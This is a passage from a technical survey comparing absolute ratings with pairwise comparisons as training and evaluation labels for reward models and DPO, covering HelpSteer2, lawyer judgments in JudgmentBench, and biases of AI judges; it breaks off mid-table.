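With human annotators, about three quarters of the disagreements between ratings and comparisons involve a tie under one method but not the other. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time. Some of the ties may come from rounding. For another analysis, Bansal and colleagues averaged three workers' ratings and rounded to a whole number. If they did the same here, averages of 4.7 and 5.3 would both have become 5.

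An agreement of 66% is still low, since guessing would give 50%, but workers who used the same method did not agree much more often. Bansal and colleagues checked how often one worker's comparison matched the majority verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 63%, so switching from comparing to rating changed the verdicts about as much as switching to another worker did. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the 63% sets three workers' combined ratings against three others' combined comparisons, and two combined judgments should agree more often than a single worker's judgment and a combined one.

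Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of both responses side by side, and these disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. Both sets of ratings used the same 1 to 7 scale, so the difference between giving a number and making a choice cannot fully explain why ratings and comparisons conflict. The average gap between the two responses' ratings was also smaller when ratings and comparisons conflicted (1.28 points) than when they agreed (1.58 points).

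Some conflicts do seem to come from the way people judged. One prompt asked for a short fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling". Neither response contained a blank. One was a short, dull question, and its raters gave it 4, 4 and 5. The other was a rambling story about an orange, and it gave away its own answer. Its raters gave it 2, 1 and 2 for breaking nearly every rule in the prompt. Yet two of the three workers who compared the responses preferred the story, one of them because it was less boring. The raters had checked each response against the instructions, while the workers who compared them had to choose between two that failed and could pick the more entertaining one.

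### What the AI labels cost

Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, or about 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison. A comparison cost twice as much because GPT-3.5 judged every pair in both orders, to check whether it favoured the response it saw first. Each prompt had five responses, which required five ratings or ten comparisons, so labelling them all cost about 3 cents with ratings and 13 cents with comparisons.

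Much of the money spent on comparisons produced no data that a Bradley-Terry reward model could use. GPT-3.5 had to choose one of the two responses, and Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie when its choice changed with the order of the responses, which happened on 47.1% of pairs. Comparisons therefore cost about 2.4 cents per pair with a winner. A better judge would probably reverse its choice less often, but similar responses are the hardest case for any judge.

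### Results that depend on the test

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, using no human labels for either. After they dropped the ties, about 25,000 comparisons remained, nearly the same as the number of ratings.

The reward models were tested with best-of-64 sampling, in which Alpaca-7B writes 64 responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Judges then compared the chosen response with one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 553 new prompts. When people compared the two responses, a random Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. The ratings-trained model's pick won 39.2% of the time, and the comparison-trained model's pick won 45.1%.

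When people rated the responses instead, the comparison-trained model's advantage disappeared. It improved on the random response by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the ratings-trained model. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the 0.7-point difference could easily be due to chance. Even the 5.9-point gap between 39.2% and 45.1% is not much larger than chance could produce.

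The pattern is more convincing because it recurred when Bansal and colleagues changed the reward model. They repeated the experiment with RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller language model, and used GPT-3.5 to judge the results. They also converted ratings into pairs and trained a third reward model on those pairs.

| Training data and loss | Win rate when GPT-3.5 compared | Win rate when GPT-3.5 rated |
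|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, Bradley-Terry loss | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings, squared-error loss | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Ratings converted into pairs, Bradley-Terry loss | 45.0% | 46.0% |

Each kind of label did best on the test that resembled it. The loss is not the main reason, because the reward model trained on ratings converted to comparisons used the same loss as the comparison-trained model and still did better when GPT-3.5 rated the responses. It also did nearly as well as the model trained on the full ratings, although the conversion dropped the 57% of pairs that tied.

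A developer who trains on comparisons and evaluates with them may therefore overestimate the improvement. Neither ratings nor comparisons are obviously the right test, because a chatbot user normally sees one response, as a rater does, but a person choosing between two chatbots compares them.

### HelpSteer2: rating two responses, then comparing them

HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. For every pair, three to five annotators from Scale AI first rated each response on five attributes, including helpfulness, using a five-point scale from 0 to 4. The same annotators then compared the two responses and wrote a justification. Wang and colleagues released these comparisons as HelpSteer2-Preference.

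The six possible verdicts were numbered from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. "Slightly better" was for small differences in clarity or formatting, or matters of taste, when both responses were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. "Much better" was for large differences, such as when one response was correct and the other wrong.

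Wang and colleagues left out the zero so that annotators would look harder for differences. Under the guidelines, annotators were to prefer the shorter of two responses that seemed otherwise tied. This tiebreaker is sensible for occasional use, but if a developer applied it to a policy whose responses were nearly all equally good, many labels would reflect only length, and training would teach the policy to write shorter responses.

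The annotators often disagreed, and Wang and colleagues filtered the labels in three steps. First, they kept the three most similar preferences for each pair and rounded their average to a whole number. Second, they dropped the pair if those three preferences spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the pairs. For example, if four annotators answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would drop the pair. Third, they dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as a pair with answers of −1, −1 and 1. This left 7,118 pairs.

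Agreement between annotators was 0.489 before filtering, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the third. Wang and colleagues describe the final figure as a sign of reliable data and note that it exceeds the 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings. But the filter selects for agreement, so even random labels would agree better after it. Dropping the zeros also removes the pairs in the middle of the scale, where annotators are most likely to disagree about which response is better. The unfiltered 0.489 is a better guide to the agreement a developer should expect from a new annotator.

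The filtering improved the reward models. The best one trained on the filtered labels got 93.7% of the pairs right on a standard test. Without the second step, accuracy fell to 92.7%, and it fell to 92.3% when every annotator's answer was also included. However, the filtering discarded about three in ten pairs after at least three people had read them, and it would discard more if the policy's responses were closer in quality.

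### Why HelpSteer2 ratings and comparisons matched

In HelpSteer2, the preference between two responses had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between their helpfulness ratings. In 93.4% of the pairs with a strong preference, the ratings were three or four points apart. The comparisons still added information when the ratings were equal, because annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of those pairs.

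The percentages Wang and colleagues report are enough to calculate how often each kind of label tied and to compare the results with those for Alpaca-7B.

| Share of pairs | Alpaca-7B, people | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ratings tied | 27.5% | 12.2% |
| Only the comparison tied | 17.5% | 7.4% |
| Both tied | 13.3% | 14.6% |
| Neither tied | 41.5% | 65.8% |

Since no HelpSteer2 annotator could call a tie, a tied comparison there means that the annotators' preferences averaged out to about zero.

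The HelpSteer2 labels match more closely partly because the same annotators gave both the ratings and the comparisons, with both responses in front of them. Someone who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to say that the second is better. The correlation of 0.90 therefore partly measures how consistent each annotator is over a few minutes. For Alpaca-7B, one group of workers rated single responses and a different group compared them, so differences in standards between the groups counted as disagreement.

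Response quality probably varied more in HelpSteer2, too. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses than of the first, which implies that several models supplied the data. Two models of different strength produce more pairs with a clear winner than one model sampled twice. Filtering also helped, because the HelpSteer2 figures leave out the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. The HelpSteer2 guidelines also ranked the criteria, putting following instructions first and correctness second, while the Alpaca-7B workers relied on a short list of criteria and their own judgment.

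Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown. For a developer who samples from a single policy, the Alpaca-7B tie rates are probably the better guide, because they also come from a single policy. The HelpSteer2 results better show what trained annotators can do when they see both responses and have clear rules.

### Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons

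HelpSteer2 has both kinds of label for the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could train reward models that differed in little except the label and the loss. They started each one from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response. The overall score is the average accuracy over four categories. The Chat-Hard category matters most here because it tests whether the reward model can tell a great response from a good one.

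| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 84.2% |
| Plain Bradley-Terry on comparisons | 91.5% | 80.3% |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 78.5% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% | 83.5% |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7% | 85.7% |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1% | 85.7% |

Regression and scaled Bradley-Terry are practically equal. On about 3,000 prompts, chance can move an accuracy of 93% by half a point. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report. They conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them. The plain Bradley-Terry model, which did not use the strength of each preference, scored 1.5 points lower than the regression model, with a larger gap on Chat-Hard.

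The comparison-trained models had no advantage on RewardBench, although it tests comparisons and the Alpaca-7B results suggested they would. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated each response with the other one in view, so their ratings may have contained most of the information a comparison would.

Combining the two kinds of label gave the best reward model. Wang and colleagues trained it on the ratings, then on the comparisons with scaled Bradley-Terry, which raised the score from 93.0% to 93.7%. They then pushed the model's weights further in the direction that training on the comparisons had moved them, which raised the score to 94.1%. They later used this model for reinforcement learning.

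The second stage needs real comparisons. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with pairs converted from the helpfulness ratings, the score stayed at 92.9%. The order of the stages also matters, since training on comparisons first and ratings second gave only 92.2%. Wang and colleagues attribute this lower score to Bradley-Terry scores lying far outside the range of the ratings, so that the second stage starts with very large errors.

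Wang and colleagues also trained models that took both responses together as input and picked the better one. The best of these scored 90.0%, below every model that rated responses separately, even though people often judge more accurately when they see both items. Wang and colleagues suspect that picking the better response is harder to learn because the model has to rate both internally before it can choose.

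### How training can use the strength of a preference

With $m$ for the strength of a preference, from 1 to 3, and $\Delta$ for the reward model's score of the chosen response minus its score of the rejected one, the margin and scaled losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Wang and colleagues work through a set of cases, five of which show the difference.

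| Predicted difference $\Delta$ | Strength $m$ | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

In the third row, the reward model ranks the pair correctly but underestimates the difference. The margin loss is 2.13, the same as for the wrongly ranked pair in the fourth row. The scaled loss is lower for the correct ranking than for the wrong one. It is also higher than the margin loss in the last row, where the model confidently prefers a much worse response.

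The size of each loss's slope determines how strongly a pair affects the reward model. At the start of training, $\Delta$ is about zero, and the plain loss has a slope of size 0.5 for every pair. The margin loss gives 0.73 for a slight preference and 0.95 for a strong one, a ratio of only 1.3. The scaled loss gives 0.5 and 1.5, a ratio of 3. Wang and colleagues add that the extra weight on strong preferences should make training more robust, because annotators make most of their mistakes on slight preferences.

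Scaling the loss by preference strength helps only if the strengths vary. About 43% of the preferences that Wang and colleagues kept were slight, and the rest were stronger. If annotators label one response "slightly better" in every pair from a policy, $m$ is always 1 and the scaled loss is identical to the plain one. A developer whose policy produces responses of very similar quality would pay annotators to record strengths and gain nothing.

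### DPO on comparisons and on converted ratings

The same data allow a direct test of whether a developer who plans to use DPO should collect comparisons or convert ratings into pairs. Wang and colleagues ran DPO on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each set of pairs and evaluated the resulting models on three benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, a GPT-4 model compares each response with one from a reference model, and in MT-Bench it rates each response from 1 to 10.

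| Training pairs | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.1% | 55.7% | 8.22 |
| Direct comparisons | 40.4% | 52.8% | 8.66 |
| Pairs converted from ratings | 32.6% | 47.7% | 8.61 |

Direct comparisons did better on all three benchmarks. The gap was well outside the margin of error on AlpacaEval, close to the margin on Arena Hard, and very small on MT-Bench. In the Alpaca-7B experiments, comparison labels also helped most when the judge compared responses and hardly at all when the judge rated them. But MT-Bench has only 160 prompts, so it may be too small to detect the difference.

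These are the most relevant results so far for a developer choosing labels for DPO, because both sets of pairs used the same prompts, responses and annotators. The results favour comparisons, but neither DPO model clearly improved on the starting model. Both scored below it on Arena Hard, and the one trained on converted ratings also scored below it on AlpacaEval.

### Reward models that learn from both at once

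Wang and colleagues trained on ratings first and then on comparisons, whereas Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained on both at the same time. One language model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and two small output layers turn that list into scores. Comparisons train the first layer, which gives a single score, through the Bradley-Terry loss. Ratings train the second, which predicts several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, through the squared error. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, so both kinds of label also update the shared language model.

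The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts and responses, so a developer could buy comparisons for most of the data and ratings for a small part of it, without having any response judged twice.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on both 40,000 comparisons and the roughly 20,000 rated responses of HelpSteer2. With Mistral-7B as the base, the rating output scored 79.9% on RewardBench, compared with 66.0% for a model trained on the ratings alone. With the smaller Gemma-2B as the base, the comparison output scored 71.0%, compared with 64.2% for a model trained on the comparisons alone. Adding the second kind of label raised both scores, but it also gave the joint models more data, so part of the gain may come from the extra labels rather than from mixing two kinds.

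In another run, a joint model with 8 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings scored 90.4%, the same as ArmoRM, a reward model of the same size trained on about 585,000 rated examples. Comparisons can apparently replace many careful ratings, which would save money if comparisons are cheaper to collect.

The theory that Zhang and colleagues offer for this is a lower bound. With $r_s$ for the comparison output's score and $r_m$ for the average of the predicted attributes, they prove that after enough training

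$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

where $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants that depend on the data. A response with a high comparison score can't have a very low predicted rating. The proof assumes that the ratings and the comparisons broadly point the same way, as they did in HelpSteer2. On data like the Alpaca-7B labels, the assumption is less safe. The bound also says little when $\varepsilon$ is large, and the theorem puts no number on it.

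Joint training helped much less when responses were similar in quality. On Chat-Hard, the accuracy of the Gemma-2B model's comparison output rose from 37.5% to 44.1%, which is still worse than guessing. The accuracy of the rating output of a Mistral-7B model trained on a larger set of AI-generated ratings fell there from 65.1% to 61.0%, although its overall score rose.

A joint reward model may be harder to exploit. Zhang and colleagues used Gemma-2B to generate up to 405 responses per prompt and had each reward model pick the best. As the number of responses grew, the plain Bradley-Terry model's picks got worse, while the joint model's picks kept improving. A larger reward model trained on preference data judged the quality of the picks, so people might not agree with these results.

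*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds a cheaper kind of absolute label to comparisons.

 The reward model in this 2026 paper gives a probability to each whole-number rating from 1 to 9 instead of producing a single score. With $p_c(i)$ for the probability that the chosen response deserves rating $i$, and $p_r(j)$ for the probability that the rejected response deserves rating $j$, the chance that the chosen response has the higher rating is

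$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_c(i) \sum_{j<i} p_r(j)$$

Training on comparisons maximizes this chance. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to ratings of 6 and 7 for the chosen response, and to ratings of 5 and 6 for the rejected one. The chosen response then has the higher rating in three of the four equally likely combinations, so $P$ is 75%. Each response's final score is its average rating, 6.5 for the chosen response and 5.5 for the rejected one.

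Comparisons alone do not tie these numbers to a fixed level of quality. Annotators therefore also label responses as good, normal or bad, and training moves the probability toward 7 to 9 for good responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. Not every response needs a label, so a developer can add labels to just part of an existing set of comparisons.

The quality labels helped when people made them carefully. On role-playing conversations, with 31,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled comparisons from other subjects, the labels raised the accuracy on pairs from 74.4% to 75.8%, and the share of prompts for which the top-scoring response was not bad from 56.1% to 59.3%. On general benchmarks, where an AI model made the quality labels and people only lightly corrected them, the average score of the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 74.2% to 73.9%.

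## Lawyers grading legal work with rubrics and with comparisons

HelpSteer2 annotators rated helpfulness in general terms. For specialised work, an expert can instead write a rubric with specific criteria for each task. Legal work is a hard test of this method because it has no answer key and lawyers disagree about what makes a memo good. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judged legal work with rubrics and with comparisons. They were faster with comparisons, and their judgments matched the intended order of quality more often than with rubrics.

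The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. One task is to make a chart of the harms that a witness describes in a deposition, and another is to revise an indemnification clause in the client's favour. Harvey's experts also wrote the rubrics, which have 2 to 26 criteria each. Responses earn points for specific content, such as a particular phrase from the deposition, and lose points for faults.

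Eleven of the 51 lawyers worked at two large American firms and took part without pay. Snorkel AI, a company that supplies human judgments to AI developers, recruited the other 40. The median lawyer had 10 years of experience. For each task, a lawyer received three outputs, one from each of three intended quality levels, and either filled in the rubric for each output or compared all three pairs. The lawyer then used the other method for the next task, so nobody judged the same task both ways. Comparisons could not end in a tie. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, or about 17 lawyers per task for each method.

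### How well prompting controlled quality

Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote all the outputs. The prompt listed six dimensions of quality: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. It set all six to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", while the task, the source documents and the formatting rules stayed the same. Claude wrote 50 outputs for each task at each level.

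To check that the levels differed, Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to compare outputs from neighbouring levels. It chose the excellent output over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good output over the intermediate one in 67 of 100. With samples this small, each figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Some of the misses may be GPT-5.4's mistakes, and others may be pairs in which the prompt didn't make one output better. If GPT-5.4 were never wrong, 69% of the pairs would be in the intended order. If it judged 80% of pairs correctly, about 82% would be in the intended order. A developer who used no judge and simply labelled the "excellent" output as chosen and the "good" one as rejected could therefore get up to three labels in ten wrong.

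Yang and colleagues wanted the levels to be close so that comparing the outputs would not be trivial. Other ways of producing the outputs, such as using models of different sizes, raised agreement to as much as 90%.

GPT-5.4 did worse when it later compared the outputs that the lawyers had judged. It preferred the higher-level output only 59.9% of the time, although a third of these pairs matched an excellent output with an intermediate one and should have been easier. When Yang and colleagues pooled its verdicts within each task, the good outputs ranked above the intermediate ones in 87% of tasks, but the excellent outputs ranked above the good ones in only 57%. A change in the prompt may explain part of the drop, because only the earlier prompt told GPT-5.4 not to reward length and let it call two outputs equal.

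### Single judgments and pooled rankings

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For rubrics, a "single judgment" in the first row means checking which of two outputs the same lawyer gave more points, and a tie counts as half right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The difference of 12.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 18.6.

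Spearman's rank correlation measures how well a ranking of the three levels matches the intended one. It is 1 if the order is perfect, 0.5 if two neighbours are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Guessing would average 0. For each task, Yang and colleagues combined all the lawyers' judgments into one ranking, using a Bradley-Terry model for the comparisons and average scores for the rubrics. They then averaged the correlations over the 30 tasks.

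Pooling makes the gap between the methods look much larger. Suppose 17 lawyers vote on which of two levels is better, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{17-k}$$

For $p = 0.669$, this gives 93%, and the pooled comparisons actually ordered 91% of the pairs of levels correctly. Pooling hardly helped with rubrics. The pooled scores ordered 57% of pairs correctly, so the gap between the two methods grew from 13 points to 34. The gap in rank correlation is larger still, because rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

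Pooling enough comparisons would eventually produce a perfect ranking, even if each judge were only slightly better than chance. In a talk about the study, published as Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Russell Yang gives the example of annotators who are right 51% of the time. A majority of about 6,800 such annotators would be right 95% of the time if their errors were independent. Pooled rubric scores, however, settle on the average score that the rubric gives each quality level, so if that average does not rise with quality, adding lawyers will not correct the order.

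The accuracy of single judgments is what mainly matters to a developer buying training labels, because a typical label comes from one person or a few people judging two specific outputs. The pooled figures apply to levels of quality rather than specific outputs, since lawyers working on the same task usually saw different outputs. Single comparisons were 66.9% accurate, so about one in three contradicted the intended order. That is about the error rate for comparing the best and worst of the four similar responses in the earlier invented example.

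Some of those contradictions may be correct, because the prompt did not always produce the intended order. If 82% of pairs were actually in that order, even a perfect judge would agree with the intended order only 82% of the time. The lawyers' real accuracy would then be about 76% when comparing and 57% when using rubrics.

Comparing also takes much less time when a developer only needs to know which of two outputs is better. Scoring both with a rubric takes 9.5 minutes. In about the same total time, five lawyers could each compare the pair, and their majority would match the intended order 79% of the time if their errors were independent.

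Comparisons helped the most experienced lawyers least. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice matched the intended order in 55.7% of comparisons and 50.6% of rubric judgments, while those with four to seven years matched it in 74.3% and 55.5%. These groups are small, but if comparisons did better because they let experts use knowledge that no rubric can list, the most senior lawyers should have gained the most.

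### How much of the preference tracked length

The outputs meant to be better were usually longer, probably because they were prompted for more depth and completeness. Yang and colleagues therefore brought lawyers back for 300 more comparisons, regenerating the lower-quality output in each pair to reverse which one was longer.

Their estimate assumes that being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it. In the simplest version of this model, $q$ is the number of percentage points that everything except length adds to the excellent output's win rate, and $\ell$ is the number that length adds or subtracts:

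$$W_{\text{longer}} = 50 + q + \ell, \qquad W_{\text{shorter}} = 50 + q - \ell$$

Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the original advantage above chance was associated with length, so $\ell$ is about twice $q$. Under the model, an excellent output therefore lost more often than it won when it was the shorter of the two.

If the same share applied to all the comparisons, length would account for about 11 of the 16.9 points above chance. Without the effect of length, comparisons would be right about 56% of the time, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. But this calculation is too harsh on comparisons, because longer memos have more room to meet the criteria, so length may have raised the rubric scores too. Length can also be a legitimate part of quality in legal work, since a good memo covers exceptions and unusual cases. The symmetric assumption is also uncertain, because it requires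 the other differences between the outputs to stay the same, and a memo that Claude rewrites to be longer may also become more complete.

The short times make it more plausible that the lawyers relied on length. A lawyer made three comparisons in about six minutes in total, although there were three pieces of legal work to read and sometimes source documents of more than 100 pages to consult. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the time saved may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer output. Comparisons in the slower half of the evaluations were right 70.8% of the time, against 64.9% in the faster half. In contrast, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, told experts to read three AI-written scientific reports individually before ranking them, and each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes.

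### What the rubrics measured and what they are good for

The weak rubric results partly reflect these particular rubrics. Harvey's criteria mostly check for specific content, but the prompt varied qualities such as depth and nuance, and Claude had the same source documents at every level. When Yang and colleagues compared the points that outputs from different levels earned on each criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The higher-level output earned more points in most of the rest. A rubric written to measure depth and nuance might have distinguished the levels better, and so might the original rubrics if the weaker outputs had left out facts.

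The study also did not test the simplest kind of absolute score, a single overall rating from 1 to 7. Such a rating would take much less time than checking up to 26 criteria, and lawyers could base it on the same overall impression that guides a comparison. The results are therefore stronger evidence against these rubrics than against absolute scores in general.

Yang and colleagues did not train a model on either kind of label, so the effect on a trained model is unknown. Snorkel AI supported the study and has a commercial interest in expert labelling, though not obviously in favouring comparisons over rubrics. The data are public, so other researchers can test new rubrics on the same outputs.

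A comparison shows which output a lawyer preferred, while a completed rubric also shows why an output scored as it did. If a policy keeps omitting the filing deadline from its memos, the scores on the deadline criterion will show it. A developer can also check each criterion separately for mistakes and reject outputs that earn less than a set share of the points.

Hwang and colleagues similarly conclude that, for scientific reports, overall preferences are best suited to ranking systems, and that checking whether a report cites its sources properly or covers the question requires judging each quality separately. The correlation between an AI judge's scores and experts' overall rankings was only 0.25 for individual reports, though it was higher for the average quality of whole systems.

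### The cost of labelling several outputs

The number of scores grows in step with the number of outputs, but the number of possible pairs grows much faster. For $n$ outputs, a lawyer gives $n$ scores or makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. If a score takes $t_s$ minutes and a comparison takes $t_c$, comparing every pair is cheaper when

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,t_c < n\,t_s, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n < 1 + \frac{2t_s}{t_c}$$

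With the lawyers' median times, the limit is 5.9.

| Outputs | Rubric scores | Time to score | Comparisons | Time to compare every pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9.5 min | 1 | 1.9 min |
| 3 | 3 | 14.2 min | 3 | 5.8 min |
| 4 | 4 | 18.9 min | 6 | 11.5 min |
| 5 | 5 | 23.7 min | 10 | 19.2 min |
| 6 | 6 | 28.4 min | 15 | 28.8 min |
| 8 | 8 | 37.8 min | 28 | 53.8 min |
| 10 | 10 | 47.3 min | 45 | 86.4 min |

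Yang and colleagues assume a rate of $125 an hour for the lawyers recruited through Snorkel AI, so a rubric score costs about $9.90 and a comparison about $4. Comparing every pair of outputs is therefore faster and cheaper than scoring each output when there are up to five. The costs are almost the same for six outputs, and scoring is cheaper for more than six.

The limit of five depends on how much longer grading with the rubric takes than comparing. Rating an image caption in the earlier experiment took only slightly longer than comparing two, so comparing every pair is faster only for two or three captions. When GPT-3.5 labeled Alpaca-7B's responses, a comparison cost about twice as much as a rating, so rating was cheaper even for two responses.

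Reading time makes the calculation less exact. The lawyers compared three outputs in all three possible pairs, so by the third comparison they had already read both outputs. With more outputs, a larger share of the comparisons would involve outputs they had already read, and the average might fall below 1.92 minutes. If a different lawyer judged each pair, the average would probably rise.

A developer can also skip most of the pairs. Comparing nine of ten outputs with the tenth takes about 17 minutes, while scoring all ten takes 47. The nine comparisons sort the outputs into those better and those worse than the tenth, which is enough to pair a better output with a worse one for DPO. Ranking the outputs within each group takes more comparisons. At the lawyers' speeds, scoring becomes faster once a developer needs more than about 2.5 comparisons per output.

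The choice of common output matters because if it is better than all the others, every comparison has the same result and the pass doesn't show how the others rank. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) finds that, with AI judges, this choice matters as much as the choice of judge. One reason is that AI judges may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A.

### AI judges under the two protocols

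All eight AI graders that Yang and colleagues tested matched the intended order more often when they compared outputs than when they filled in rubrics. GPT-5.4 matched it in 59.9% of comparisons but only 42.7% of rubric judgments, worse than guessing. The outputs meant to be better earned more points for content but also lost more in deductions, probably in part because longer outputs give graders more places to find fault. Leaving out the deductions improved GPT-5.4's rankings substantially and made little difference to the lawyers'. Developers who have AI graders apply rubrics should therefore check whether the deductions alone reverse the order.

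In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AI judges. They tested four open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge either compared two responses or scored one response from 1 to 7.

In one experiment, Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two chatbot responses judges preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing response to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. When the judges compared the two responses, they switched to the rewritten one in about 35% of cases, but the rewriting reversed the order of their scores in only about 9%. Some of the switches may have been reasonable, since a clearer or more confident answer can be more useful.

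A second experiment avoids that problem because a program could check the right answer. The prompts asked for a fixed format, such as exactly three paragraphs with certain keywords, and the judges had to consider only whether a response followed these instructions. When two responses followed all the instructions and differed only in style, the judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time. When the judges compared the same responses directly, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. When one response broke an instruction but sounded assertive, the two larger judges often preferred it in a comparison but still gave the correct response a higher score.

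The two sets of results are compatible if surface features influence AI judges more when they compare responses than when they score each one alone. In the lawyers' data, the longer output was usually the one meant to be better, so a judge that favoured length would match the intended order more often. Tripathi and colleagues added the attractive style to the worse response or to one of two equal ones, so favouring surface features led to errors. The tasks also differ, since a format is easy to check in a single response, while the depth of a legal analysis may be easier to judge beside another.

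A stable score can also be inaccurate, because a judge that gives most responses the same number is hard to distract but rarely distinguishes better responses from worse ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of responses. When GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, it gave tied scores in 3,662 pairs where one response was better by the reference standard. When it then compared the responses in those pairs, it picked a winner almost every time and was right 78.5% of the time.

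Weaker judges may pick winners where they can detect no difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, two small OpenAI models, on pairs whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Both models still chose a winner, but their choices often changed when the comparison was repeated, especially where the scores were nearly equal. Developers can find such pairs inexpensively before training on them by repeating each comparison with the responses in both orders.

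Scores may sometimes order responses well enough and only need rescaling. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) finds that the advantage of comparing research papers disappeared after recalibration. It concludes that AI reviewers who scored papers ordered them no worse than those who compared them, but put the scores in the wrong place on the scale. DPO uses only the order, so it would gain nothing from comparisons in that case.

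Position bias can also occur when an AI judge scores one response at a time. A judge with a rubric chooses from a list of score descriptions, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that six judges favoured certain positions in that list. A developer can detect this by shuffling the descriptions, just as swapping the two responses detects position bias in a comparison. Neither check detects a preference for longer responses. That preference is probably the larger risk when the responses come from one policy, because they tend to share a style but can still differ in length.

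## Making training pairs from one model's own responses

A developer who can only sample from a policy can still make training pairs by drawing $n$ responses to each prompt and ranking them. Usually, a reward model or AI judge gives each response an absolute score. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) call this the conventional strategy in *Finding the Sweet Spot* and note that as few as five responses per prompt can bring large gains.

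The scores are used only to pick the pair and are not an input to DPO. A judge could also find the best and worst of 16 responses by comparing them, but this would take 22 comparisons instead of 16 scores.

The models in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which work in Japanese and English, were trained without reinforcement learning. They first learned to imitate example answers and then went through DPO, with separate pairs for each model. The developers also used absolute scores to filter the example answers, which comparisons cannot do. They kept an answer only if an AI judge gave it 5 out of 5 for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality.

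### What extra samples buy

If the quality of a policy's responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the average gap between the best and worst of $n$ samples is a multiple of $s$ that depends only on $n$. The last column uses $s = 0.3$ points on a scale from 1 to 7, about the spread of the four similar responses in the earlier invented example.

| Samples | Average distance from best to worst | If $s = 0.3$ |
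|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.13s$ | 0.34 |
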